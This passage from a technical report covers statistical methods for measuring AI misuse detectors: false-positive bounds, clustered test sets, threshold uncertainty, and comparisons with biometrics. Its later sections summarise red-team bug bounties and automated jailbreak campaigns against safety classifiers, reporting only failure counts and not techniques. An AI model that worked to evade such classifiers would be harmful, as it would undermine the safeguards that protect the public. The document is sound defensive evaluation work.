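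Collecting more attempts per person only partly makes up for having fewer people. Mansfield and Wayman note that ten attempts from each of a hundred people don't give the certainty of one attempt from each of a thousand, because some of the variance shrinks only as the number of people grows. They recommend recruiting as many people as practicable before collecting repeat attempts. Repeats can still be worthwhile when recruitment takes most of the effort. In their example, the same effort yields either 240 people who make one genuine attempt each or 200 people who make six. The second option is better unless the correlation between one person's attempts exceeds 0.8.

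### Resampling people instead of comparisons

The ordinary bootstrap resamples individual comparisons, which treats them as independent. Several versions for biometrics resample people instead, and they differ in which comparisons they include with each person.

The subsets bootstrap comes from Bolle, Ratha and Pankanti (2004), in *Error analysis of pattern recognition systems*. They took the idea from the moving blocks bootstrap, which resamples whole blocks of data to preserve the dependence inside them. In the form that Fogliato and colleagues analyse, the tester draws N people with replacement and includes all of each drawn person's comparisons. The comparison of A with B is therefore included whenever A is drawn, whether or not B is. The resamples vary in whether they include A, but the people A is compared with stay fixed, so the resamples vary too little. Fogliato and colleagues' formula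 for this bias implies that, in a large test, the subsets bootstrap recovers between a quarter and a half of the true variance, so its intervals are 50% to 71% as wide as they should be.

After drawing the people, the two-level bootstrap also redraws individual comparisons within each person's set. This adds some variance, but still not enough.

The vertex bootstrap, which social scientists developed for networks, draws N people with replacement and keeps only the comparisons between people who were drawn. If A is drawn twice and B three times, the comparison of A with B counts six times. Two copies of A can't sensibly be compared with each other, so the method uses the overall average rate for that pair. The double-or-nothing bootstrap instead gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 by coin toss, and weights each comparison by the product of its two people's weights. Both methods account for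 both people in a comparison and give the right variance in large samples.

Fogliato and colleagues tested how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true rate. They simulated test sets of 50 people with five images each, up to a thousand times per setting, at true rates they had fixed by choosing the threshold on much larger simulated sets. Their results for the false match rate were:

| Interval | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% |
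|---|---|---|
| Wilson, assuming independence | too narrow | too narrow |
| Wilson, variance adjusted for shared people | about right | about right |
| Subsets bootstrap | too narrow | too narrow |
| Two-level bootstrap | too narrow | too narrow |
| Vertex bootstrap | about right | too wide to be useful |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | about right | too wide to be useful |

No bootstrap was reliable at a true false-match rate of 0.01%. Fifty people with five images each give 30,625 comparisons, about as many as 245 people with one image each. At that rate, these comparisons produce three false matches on average, which is too few for resampling to reveal much about the spread of errors.

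The authors repeated the test with real photographs from MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police mugshots, again drawing 50 people at a time. At an error rate of 0.01%, the vertex and double-or-nothing intervals missed the true rate far too often, and the adjusted Wilson interval was better but not exact. At 0.1% and 1%, the intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended. The method assumes that different people's images are independent, and the authors suggest that mugshots taken on the same day with the same camera and lighting may violate this. They recommend the adjusted Wilson interval for low error rates and strongly advise against the unadjusted Wilson interval and the subsets and two-level bootstraps.

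Ignoring the dependence does more harm as the test grows, because the neglected term multiplies r by the number of people. In the simulations, the coverage of the unadjusted Wilson interval fell as people were added. Li and colleagues found a more severe case with four palmprint matchers and three databases of 51, 213 and 261 people. They used a variant of the subsets bootstrap that redraws pairs of people, and their nominal 90% intervals contained the reference rate between 1% and 69% of the time. On the largest database, coverage was at most 15% for all four matchers. Their remedy divides the comparisons into rounds in which nobody appears twice, bootstraps each round separately and averages the interval limits. This raised coverage in 11 of the 12 combinations of matcher and database, but coverage still ranged from 21% to 100%, and they concede that they have no proof that averaged limits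 form a valid interval.

Intervals that are too narrow can also make equally accurate systems look different. Fogliato and colleagues give a simulated example of two matchers with the same true error rate. A tester would conclude that one is worse from the unadjusted Wilson, subsets or two-level intervals, but not from the other three methods.

### Goats, lambs and wolves

The correlation arises because some people produce many more errors than others. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) named four types of people, and biometric testers still use the names. Sheep are the ordinary majority. Goats are people the system often fails to recognize, so they raise the false non-match rate. Lambs are people whose stored records others easily match, and wolves are people who easily match others' records, so both raise the false match rate.

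The authors looked for these types in the results of a 1998 speaker-recognition evaluation by NIST. To exclude differences caused by equipment, they kept only women who had used the same type of telephone microphone, and they reran one system to score every test recording against every speaker. This gave them 399,462 comparisons between different speakers. Statistical tests for goats, lambs and wolves rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that all speakers are alike. The authors doubt that the types are separate groups and think people more likely differ by degree.

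Their best-known figure is that the most goat-like quarter of speakers caused 75% of the misses, but it rests on only about five misses, because the data contained just 535 comparisons of a speaker with herself and the count used a 1% miss rate. The evidence for lambs and wolves comes from far more comparisons, but those errors were spread more evenly across speakers. They also cite a result from the previous year's data that is more informative about false-positive rates. Different random selections of speakers changed the false-alarm rate ninefold at the same miss rate.

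For an AI monitor, the closest equivalent to wolves is users whose harmless work resembles misuse, while lambs have no obvious equivalent. Suppose that 1% of users are toxicologists and the like, and that a detector flags 5% of their exchanges but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The average FPR is then 0.06%, though hardly any individual user has a rate near that. A tester who samples 100 users has a 37% chance of including no toxicologists and measuring about 0.01%, a 37% chance of including one and measuring about 0.06%, and an 18% chance of including two and measuring about 0.11%. Collecting more exchanges from the same 100 users would make the measured rate look more precise without bringing it closer to the true average.

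### What the FIDO Alliance requires

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, has turned these ideas into a pass-or-fail test. Its *Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the rules, dated January 2025, as active. The rules cover fingerprint, face, eye and voice recognition in login devices, and remote identity checks that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. An accredited laboratory recruits the subjects and runs the test.

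| Certification | Subjects | False accept rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Login device, Levels 1 and 2 | 25 | 1% |
| Login device, Levels 1+ and 2+ | 245 | 0.01% |
| Remote face check, Level 1 | 25 | 1% |
| Remote face check, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% |

For login devices, Level 2 differs from Level 1 by requiring more resistance to fakes such as gelatin fingers. One paragraph of the rules instead assigns the 0.01% limit to Levels 2 and 2+, but that conflicts with the document's table of levels and its section on the number of subjects.

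Each subject enrols and then makes ten genuine login transactions, which the laboratory stores. The vendor fixes the threshold beforehand. The laboratory then compares each person's stored transactions with everyone else's enrolled reference, which gives up to 597,800 comparisons for 245 subjects. Up to four fingers or both eyes of one person may count as separate subjects, as long as at least 123 different people take part. Comparisons between two fingers of the same person don't count.

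The laboratory estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap that Mansfield and Wayman described in 2002. It draws subjects with replacement, then for each drawn subject it draws other people's references and that subject's own transactions. It does this at least 1,000 times. The device passes if 80% of the resulting rates lie below the limit. If there are no false accepts, the 80% version of the rule of three applies and gives an upper bound of 1.61/n, or 0.0054% for 29,890 pairs.

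A confidence level of 80% is low by the standards of the previous section, since a device exactly at the limit would pass about one time in five. The FIDO Alliance argues that vendors aim well below the limit because they can't risk failing. It simulated 298,900 comparisons to show what the choice means:

| One-sided confidence level | False accepts allowed | Average rate at that count |
|---|---|---|
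| 68% | 27 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 80% | 23 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 95% | 17 | 1 in 18,000 |

The simulation scattered the errors at random over the comparisons, as if there were no lambs or wolves. In that case the bootstrap is slightly strict, because the Poisson distribution would allow 24 errors at 80% and 20 at 95%. Real errors cluster, and the bootstrap only partly accounts for that. It redraws subjects, so the resamples vary as they should when there is a wolf. But it draws new references for each subject, so the many false accepts against one lamb mostly average out. The bootstrap closely resembles the two-level bootstrap that Fogliato and colleagues advise against, and its upper limit may be too low for the same reason.

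Vendors may claim stricter rates based on their own data, which is called self-attestation. They can claim rates from 1 in 10,000, which requires 245 subjects, to 1 in 100,000, which requires 775, always with a false reject rate of at most 5%. For the login levels with only 25 subjects, vendors must attest to at least 1 in 10,000, so the stricter figure at those levels comes from the vendor, not the laboratory. The laboratory reviews the vendor's report and checks that the average rate in its own bootstrap is no higher than the claim. For a claim of 1 in 100,000 and a full set of 597,800 comparisons, this allows about five false accepts. If the laboratory's average is higher, the attested value does not go into the device's public metadata.

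### Templates, users and repositories in AI test sets

Developers of misuse detectors often make benign test prompts by filling in templates, such as "How does [chemical] affect [organ]?", or by asking a language model for variations on a few examples. Real traffic comes in clusters too, since one user sends many messages and many coding sessions involve the same repository.

Most such test sets have a simpler structure than fingerprint comparisons, because each prompt belongs to one cluster and not to two. For clusters of m prompts each, the variance of the measured rate exceeds that of independent prompts by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

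1 + (m − 1)r.

Here r is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same cluster. It is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference, and 1 if the detector always flags either all of a template's prompts or none.

A test set of 10,000 benign prompts, 100 from each of 100 templates, has a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 when r = 0.1. Its effective sample size is therefore 10,000/10.9, or about 920. If the detector flags nothing, the upper limit on its FPR is 3/920, or 0.33%. Treating all 10,000 prompts as independent would give a limit of 0.03%.

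A worked example gives almost the same limit. Suppose the detector flags one in ten prompts from 3% of the templates a tester might write, and none from the rest. This corresponds to an r of about 0.1 and an FPR of 0.3%. With 100 prompts per template, any of these problem templates in the test would almost certainly produce a false positive. But the chance that 100 randomly chosen templates include no problem templates is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a test with no false positives gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the FPR. This is about the worst case for r = 0.1. If false-positive rates varied more gradually across templates, following a beta distribution, the limit would be nearer 0.13%. The design effect therefore gives a cautious limit, which suits a safety claim.

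Spreading the same 10,000 prompts over more templates recovers much of the loss:

| Correlation r | 100 templates, 100 prompts each: effective size | Upper limit, no flags | 1,000 templates, 10 prompts each: effective size | Upper limit, no flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,030 | 0.06% | 9,170 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 920 | 0.33% | 5,260 | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 330 | 0.92% | 2,700 | 0.11% |
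| 1 | 100 | 3% | 1,000 | 0.3% |

However many variations a developer generates, the effective size can't exceed the number of templates divided by r. If r = 0.1, a hundred templates count as at most 1,000 independent prompts. Supporting an FPR of 0.05% takes 6,000 independent prompts without a flag, so the developer would need more than 600 templates at the same r.

When the test does produce false flags, the tester can estimate the design effect from the data. Suppose the detector flags 20 of the 10,000 prompts (0.2%), ten in each of two templates. Mansfield and Wayman give the variance for repeated attempts by the same people, and it carries over directly:

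Variance = Σ(pᵢ − p̂)² / (k(k − 1)),

where k is the number of templates, pᵢ is the share of flagged prompts in template i, and p̂ is the overall rate. For these numbers the variance is 9.9 times the one for independent prompts, which gives an effective size of about 1,010 and r = 0.09. If the 20 flags had come from 20 different templates, the factor would have been below 1 and there would be no sign of clustering.

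The bootstrap needs the matching change. The tester redraws whole templates, each with all its prompts, instead of single prompts. For traffic data, users or repositories take the place of templates. Where clusters are nested, as with exchanges within sessions within users, the tester should redraw the outermost ones and keep everything inside them together. For the example with two bad templates, the 95% intervals are:

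| Method | Interval for the FPR |
|---|---|
| Wilson, 10,000 independent prompts | 0.13% to 0.31% |
| Bootstrap by prompt | 0.12% to 0.29% |
| Bootstrap by template | 0 to 0.5% |
| Wilson, effective size of 1,010 | 0.06% to 0.72% |

The first two intervals are much too narrow. Of the others, the Wilson interval is safer when few clusters contain errors. The closest evidence is Fogliato and colleagues' results for the false non-match rate, because each comparison of two images of one person also belongs to a single cluster. When the true rate was 0.1%, all the bootstrap intervals contained it far too rarely, because many of the simulated tests had no errors to resample. On the mugshots, however, every interval, including Wilson, contained the true rate too rarely when that rate was 1%.

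A test with no false flags can't be used to estimate r, because r measures how false flags cluster. The developer can instead lower the threshold until the detector flags a few dozen benign prompts, and calculate r at that threshold. In the simulated matching tests, the correlation was larger at higher error rates. If detectors behave the same way, this method will overestimate r, which makes the resulting limit more cautious. Otherwise the developer can report the limit for several plausible values of r, as in the table of templates above.

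When clusters differ in size, large clusters count for more, so m should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, not the average size. If 99 users contribute five sessions each and one user contributes 505, the average is ten sessions per user, but the corrected m is about 258. With r = 0.1, those 1,000 sessions count as fewer than 40 independent sessions. Capping the number of sessions per user avoids this problem.

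Prompts may also be related in two ways at once. If a developer crosses 100 templates with 100 chemicals, each prompt shares its template with 99 others and its chemical with another 99, much as a fingerprint comparison involves two people. The design effect is then 1 + 99r₁ + 99r₂, where r₁ is the correlation within a template and r₂ the correlation within a chemical. If r₁ is 0.1 and r₂ is 0.05, the 10,000 prompts are worth about 630 independent ones, and a test with no false positives supports an upper limit of only 0.48% on the false-positive rate. If a single language model wrote all the prompts, they also form one cluster by source, and no calculation on the test set can show how the detector would respond to prompts from another source.

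These corrections could change the published results considerably. The 3,217 benign coding sessions on which Alfano and colleagues tested their monitors give an upper limit of 0.09% if the sessions are independent, but the limit would be 0.23% if they came from 200 equally active users and r were 0.1. If the roughly 81 benign prompts used to test Anthropic's nuclear classifier were variations on 20 examples, with r = 0.3, they would count as about 42 independent prompts, and the upper limit would rise from 3.7% to about 7%. The user count, the number of examples and both correlations are invented for illustration. Readers could replace them with real values if developers published the number of clusters and the number of false flags in each.

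## Setting the threshold and then measuring recall

Developers usually set a detector's threshold by scoring benign examples and choosing a score that only the desired share of them reaches. They then measure recall at that threshold and publish a result such as "80% recall at 0.1% FPR". Both numbers are estimates, and the 0.1% is often the less certain one. It is the false-positive rate on the benign examples used to set the threshold, and the true rate can be several times higher or lower.

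### How far the true rate can be from the target

Suppose the developer has n independent benign scores, all different, and flags every case that scores at or above the k-th highest. On those n examples the FPR is exactly k/n. To find the true rate, give each benign example a number u, the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. A random benign example has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth and a 1% chance of being in the top hundredth, so u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The true FPR is the k-th smallest of the n values of u, which follows a beta distribution:

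true FPR ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The mean of u is k/(n + 1) and its standard deviation is about √k/n. Both formulas hold for any detector, because u depends only on the order of the scores.

With 1,000 benign examples and the threshold at the highest score, the true FPR is 0.1% on average, but its 95% range runs from about 0.003% to 0.37%. It exceeds 0.1% in 37% of cases and 0.3% in 5%. More benign examples narrow the range:

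| Benign examples | Threshold at | 95% range of the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | highest score | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 10th highest | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 30th highest | 0.07% to 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 100th highest | 0.08% to 0.12% |

When the threshold is set at the k-th highest benign score, the relative spread of the true false-positive rate is about 1/√k. This is the same as for counting k errors, so the rule of 30 also applies to a threshold at the 30th-highest score.

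An uncertain threshold makes recall uncertain. Detector A from the first section has a recall of 62% at a true FPR of 0.1%. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest of 1,000 benign scores, it will usually fall between 2.68 and 4.05, and recall drops from 69% to 43% across that range. Two developers could therefore report recalls of 45% and 67% for the same detector, both "at 0.1% FPR", even if each tested it on unlimited misuse examples.

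Developers could show this uncertainty by reporting recall at two thresholds. Among 10,000 benign examples, an average of 10 score above the true 0.1% threshold, and the number is between 4 and 17 in more than 95% of samples. In those samples, the true threshold is between the 4th-highest and the 18th-highest score, so recall at those two scores gives a range for recall at a true FPR of 0.1%. With only 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that none scores above the true threshold. The developer can't rule out a true threshold above every observed score, so they have no lower limit for recall.

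### A threshold with a guarantee

The goal of Neyman–Pearson classification is to catch as many positives as possible while keeping the FPR below a fixed limit. The usual practice is to choose the lowest threshold at which the observed FPR stays within the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 negatives and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true FPR within the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the observed FPR over several subsets of the data, did no better.

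The same practice does worse at very low rates. With 1,000 benign examples and a limit of 0.1%, the developer can accept one false flag, so they set the threshold just above the second-highest benign score. The observed FPR is 0.1%, but the true rate averages 0.2% and exceeds the limit 74% of the time.

Tong and colleagues add a tolerance d, the acceptable probability that the true FPR exceeds the limit a. They set aside benign examples that played no part in training and use them only to choose the threshold. A threshold at the k-th highest score exceeds the limit if fewer than k of the n examples fall in the top share a of benign traffic. The probability of that is

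Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The developer takes the largest k for which this probability is at most d. The strictest choice is k = 1, for which it equals (1 − a)ⁿ, so the method needs at least

n ≥ log d / log(1 − a)

benign examples. For a limit of 0.1% and a tolerance of 5%, that is 2,995. For 0.05%, it is 5,990. With fewer examples, even a threshold at the highest benign score doesn't give the guarantee.

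These numbers match those from the rule of three because the two problems are the same. If the threshold is set at the highest of n benign scores, its FPR exceeds the limit a exactly when none of those scores falls in the top share a of all benign scores. The probability of this is the same as the probability that a detector with an FPR of a flags none of n benign examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the minimum applies only to the benign examples set aside for the threshold, not to the training data. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to data arranged in multi-dimensional arrays.

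A guarantee based on the minimum number of examples lowers recall somewhat, because the threshold has to be stricter than necessary in most cases. The following table shows the loss for detector A, with an FPR limit of 0.1% and a tolerance of 5%. Recall is calculated at the average true FPR.

| Benign examples | Threshold at | Average true FPR | Recall of detector A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | highest score | 0.033% | 56% |
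| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% | 58% |
| 30,000 | 21st highest | 0.070% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% | 61% |

With perfect knowledge of benign traffic, recall would be 62%, so detector A loses at most six percentage points of recall on average. A detector whose misuse scores lie closer together near the threshold would lose more.

Tong and colleagues assume that the benign examples are independent and come from the same population as future cases. Related examples weaken the guarantee. The 10,000 prompts from 100 templates in the previous section were equivalent to only about 920 independent prompts. By that estimate, they are too few to guarantee a limit of 0.1%, although 10,000 independent prompts would be more than enough.

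### When many cases have the same score

The calculations above also assume that no two scores are equal. A language model that grades conversations from 0 to 100 gives many of them the same score, and a threshold has to include all conversations with the same score or none of them. Suppose a developer can accept 38 false flags, and the detector gives 23 benign sessions a score above 80 and another 20 a score of exactly 80. The developer can have 23 false flags or 43, but nothing in between.

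Alfano and colleagues encountered this problem when they set thresholds to flag at most 1% of 3,846 benign validation sessions, or 38 sessions. Their probe, which gives continuous scores, flagged 38. Kimi K3, which gives whole-number scores, flagged only 23, so at least 16 sessions must have shared the next score down, and including them would have exceeded the limit. This puts Kimi K3 at a disadvantage in the comparison, because its recall at the 1% setting was measured at a validation FPR of 0.6%.

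For a fairer comparison, the evaluator can flag a random share of the tied cases, which uses up the false-positive allowance exactly. Alfano and colleagues get the same result on average when they calculate partial areas, by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points on the ROC curve. But an operator may not want to flag users at random. A detector can avoid this problem by using a finer score than a whole-number grade, such as the probability a language model assigns to the answer "harmful".

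### Fixing the threshold before the test

If a developer sets the threshold using the benign half of the test set, the FPR on that test always equals the target. With a target of 0.1%, it would be 0.1% whether the detector is good or bad, so it provides no evidence that the FPR will stay at the target on new data. To test the threshold, the developer has to set it on one set of benign examples and count the false flags on another.

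NIST has made this part of its speaker-recognition evaluations. A participating system listens to two recordings and gives a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the same person is speaking in both. In its plan for the 2024 evaluation, NIST (2024) scores each system by

cost = miss rate + β × FPR,

where β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − P) / P, and P is the assumed share of trials in which the speakers match. NIST gives both kinds of error the same cost and uses P = 1% and P = 0.5%, so β is 99 and 199. If the likelihood ratios are correct, the best threshold is log β. At P = 0.5%, for example, the odds against a match are 199 to 1 before the system hears anything, so the evidence must favour a match by more than 199 to 1 before accepting it is worthwhile.

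NIST calculates the "actual cost" at these thresholds, which participants know in advance. It also calculates a "minimum cost" at whichever threshold is best once the answers are known. The difference between these costs measures how well a system's scores work with a preset threshold, a property called calibration. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) similarly describes calibration as the ability to set a threshold properly.

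The actual cost can be several times the minimum cost. In an invented example, a system misses 10% of matches at its best threshold and has an FPR of 0.05%, so its minimum cost is 0.10 + 199 × 0.0005, or 0.20. If all its scores are too high by the same amount, the preset threshold is too lenient, and the system might miss only 6% of matches but have an FPR of 0.4%. The actual cost is then 0.86, not much better than the cost of 1 for a system that never accepts anyone. The minimum cost is still 0.20, because the order of the scores has not changed.

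For the 2021 evaluation, NIST gave participants development recordings from 20 people who did not appear in the test. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the best audio systems were well calibrated, even though the test mixed languages and types of recording. Systems that combined voice and face made fewer errors but still had large calibration gaps, mostly because of the face-recognition part. Participants in the 2024 evaluation adjusted scores according to recording conditions, which reduced the effect of comparing a telephone call with a video soundtrack (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025, *Analysis of the ABC Classification Backends for NIST SRE24*).

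Cancer-screening researchers take the same precaution when they "lock" a test before a validation study, fixing the algorithm and the cut-off before they compare any results with diagnoses. Under STARD, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should distinguish cut-offs they specified in advance from those they explored afterwards.

Machine-learning papers usually report "recall at 0.1% FPR" at a threshold the evaluator takes from the test results, so it corresponds to NIST's minimum cost. This measure is a fair way to compare how well detectors separate misuse from benign traffic. An operator who has to choose a threshold in advance also needs to know the recall and FPR it produces on new data. These correspond to NIST's actual cost.

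Alfano and colleagues report both of these. They found that benign user requests and benign model responses have different score distributions, so they gave each its own threshold and shifted both together until the detector met its limit on the validation sessions. On new sessions from the same sources, the nine detectors with a 1% limit had FPRs between 0.46% and 1.33%. On single requests about hacking, six detectors with the same limit had FPRs between 0.13% and 2.40%.

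These differences can reverse a comparison. On the hacking requests at the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 52.7%. But the probe flagged 15 of the 750 benign requests, while DeepSeek flagged one. At its looser setting, DeepSeek flagged 17 benign requests and caught 74.8% of harmful ones. The probe therefore had higher recall at the same nominal setting, but DeepSeek had higher recall at about the same observed FPR.

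Alfano and colleagues state that they kept the thresholds fixed while resampling the test data, so their published standard errors don't include the uncertainty in the thresholds. A threshold that flags 38 of 3,846 independent validation sessions has a true FPR between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

### What counts as catching misuse

Testers have far fewer misuse cases than benign ones, but estimating recall takes fewer cases than estimating a very low FPR. If a detector catches 80 of 100 misuse cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is 71% to 87%. That interval is wide, but an operator can still use it to tell a useful detector from a useless one. For recall, deciding what to count is harder than getting enough cases.

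Alfano and colleagues divided each session into passages and labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. At the 1% setting, their probe flagged 80.2% of the sessions that contained harm, but only 65.0% of the harmful passages. The session figure is higher because one flag anywhere in a session is enough to flag the whole session.

A flag can also come too late. Of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the probe at its 5% setting flagged 94%, but the first flag did not always coincide with the first harmful passage:

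| First flag | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 279 |
| During the first harmful passage | 1,586 |
| After the first harmful passage | 795 |
| No flag | 168 |

Only 66% of the harmful sessions therefore had a flag by the end of the first harmful passage. That figure is closer to the relevant recall than 94% if the detector is meant to stop the model before it helps, but 94% is appropriate for an operator who reviews accounts afterwards. Some of the early flags may have caught harm that the labels missed, and others may be false alarms in sessions that later turned harmful.

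### Casual misuse and deliberate attacks

Biometric testers keep results for casual impostors and deliberate attackers separate, because a matcher can be excellent against the first group and poor against the second. The false match rate measures how often the system accepts casual impostors, who present their own face or finger and hope to match someone else's. Deliberate attackers use an object made to fool the system, such as a mask or an artificial finger.

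Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing resistance to such fakes, testers calculate a separate error rate for each type of fake and report the highest rate among fakes that take a similar amount of skill and effort. An average would depend on which fakes the tester happened to include, but an attacker can choose the fake that works best.

The same reasoning applies to misuse detectors. Suppose a tester tries ten types of attack a hundred times each, and the detector catches 99% of nine types but only 40% of the tenth. The average recall is 93%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type will evade the detector about 60% of the time. Testing ten more types that it catches 99% of the time would raise the average to 96% without making the detector any safer.

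Reporting recall for the worst type requires enough attempts of each type. If a detector truly catches 90% of every type and the tester makes only 20 attempts with each of ten types, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 80% by chance. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1% of a given type takes about 300 independent attempts without a miss.

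A replay of attacks on Reflection AI's model Beam shows how much the result depends on the unit counted. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, had used an automated attacker to try to make the model carry out 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the successful attacks and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the model's response. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, a 93% reduction. But the number of behaviours with at least one successful attack fell from 77 to 16, only a 79% reduction. The second figure is more relevant to a persistent attacker, who needs only one success.

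Even that figure may be too favourable, because the automated attacker had worked against Beam without the probe and so got no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe flagged would try to avoid the flags. Recall on recorded attacks therefore measures performance against attackers who don't adapt to the detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests Google's misuse probes on recorded and adaptive attacks separately. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, acknowledges that its detectors still need testing against adaptive attacks.

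### Thirteen failures against one

The most direct way to test a detector against adaptive attackers is to pay people to defeat it. Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse this way. They gave participants eight forbidden questions and counted a serious failure whenever a single attack method got detailed answers to more than five of them. An answer counted as detailed if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. The oldest version had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the newest had one in 198,000.

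The authors compare the failure rates but give no intervals for them in their summary table. The Poisson distribution gives these exact 95% intervals:

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
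| Production system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The newest system's failure rate is about a quarter of the oldest system's, but the intervals overlap widely. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so a direct test is better. The newest system received 22% of the attempts made on these two systems. If both had the same failure rate, each of the 14 failures would have a 22% chance of being in the newest system, and the probability of finding no more than one there would be about 0.15. The data are compatible with the newest system's rate being anywhere from more than 99% lower to 80% higher than the oldest system's. If testers had made twice as many attempts on the newest system and found two failures, its observed rate would have been the same, but the probability of finding so few failures there would have been about 0.05.

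The three newer systems had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, or 0.81 per 100,000. All three evaluate the model's answer together with the user's request, which the previous generation did not do. If this change made no difference, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would be about 0.045. This is modest evidence that the newer design is better, and it is weakened because the grouping was not planned before the test.

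The Poisson calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not. Participants try something, look at the response and change their approach, often over many hours, so a serious failure results from a series of related attempts. Someone who finds a weakness may also use it in several successful attacks. If a few people found most of the 13 failures, the true interval is wider than the one in the table.

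The test conditions also changed between versions. The classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign, Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. For the last two campaigns, the company replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and stopped charging attempts against a participant's credits. Free attempts could lower the number of failures per attempt, because participants have less reason to choose their attempts carefully, but the company also gave participants sample questions and grading criteria, which could raise it. The total number of attempts includes only participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, so it depends partly on the classifier under test.

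Hours of work might be a better denominator than attempts, but estimates of hours are also uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated from usage logs that an earlier campaign with 405 invited participants involved 4,720 hours of work, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar method to estimate 1,736 hours for the newest system.

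They offer two other results from the live tests, but neither adds much evidence. Four attacks on the oldest system answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, while no attack on the newest system did. But the oldest system's campaign was larger, and if both systems had the same rate of such attacks, there would be a 37% chance of all four occurring in that campaign. Participants had also found no such attack on the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

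The other result is that the quickest serious failure on the newest system took 30 hours to find, longer than on any other version. But the newest system had only one serious failure, while the oldest had 13. Even if failures were equally hard to find on both systems, the newest system's single time would be longer than the shortest of the oldest system's 13 times in 13 cases out of 14.

A test on recorded attacks provides more precise evidence about the classifiers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack campaigns, all from participants whose exchanges were not in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, so that all had the same nominal FPR. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a language-model classifier that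 needs much more compute. The two combined let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

The weights for each combination were chosen on the same attacks used to measure its success, which slightly favours the combinations. The effect is probably small for the best one, because equal weights worked almost as well. An attack also counted as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared. The recorded attacks are good evidence that adding the probe improves detection of known methods. The evidence on attackers who adapt to the new system still comes from the live campaign, which had one serious failure.

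## Estimating rates too small to count directly

A developer with 10,000 benign examples can't show by counting that a detector's false-positive rate is 0.001%. The lowest nonzero rate the test can produce is 0.01%, and a test with no false flags supports only an upper limit of 0.03%. Biometric tests have the same limitation. According to *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024), a counted false match rate can't support a security claim of a rate below one over the number of comparisons. To estimate lower rates, developers can extrapolate the distribution of benign scores past the highest one observed, choose more carefully which conversations to label, or multiply the error rates of several checks.

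### Extending the tail of the scores

Unlike a tail model, which uses the scores themselves, counting ignores how close each benign example came to being flagged. If two detectors each flag none of 10,000 benign examples, counting gives them the same upper limit on the false-positive rate, even if one detector's highest score was just under the threshold and the other's was far below it.

The usual tail model comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the chance of extreme winds and tsunamis. For many kinds of distribution, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cut-off approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If a share q of benign scores exceeds the cut-off u, the share that exceeds u + y is about

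q × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

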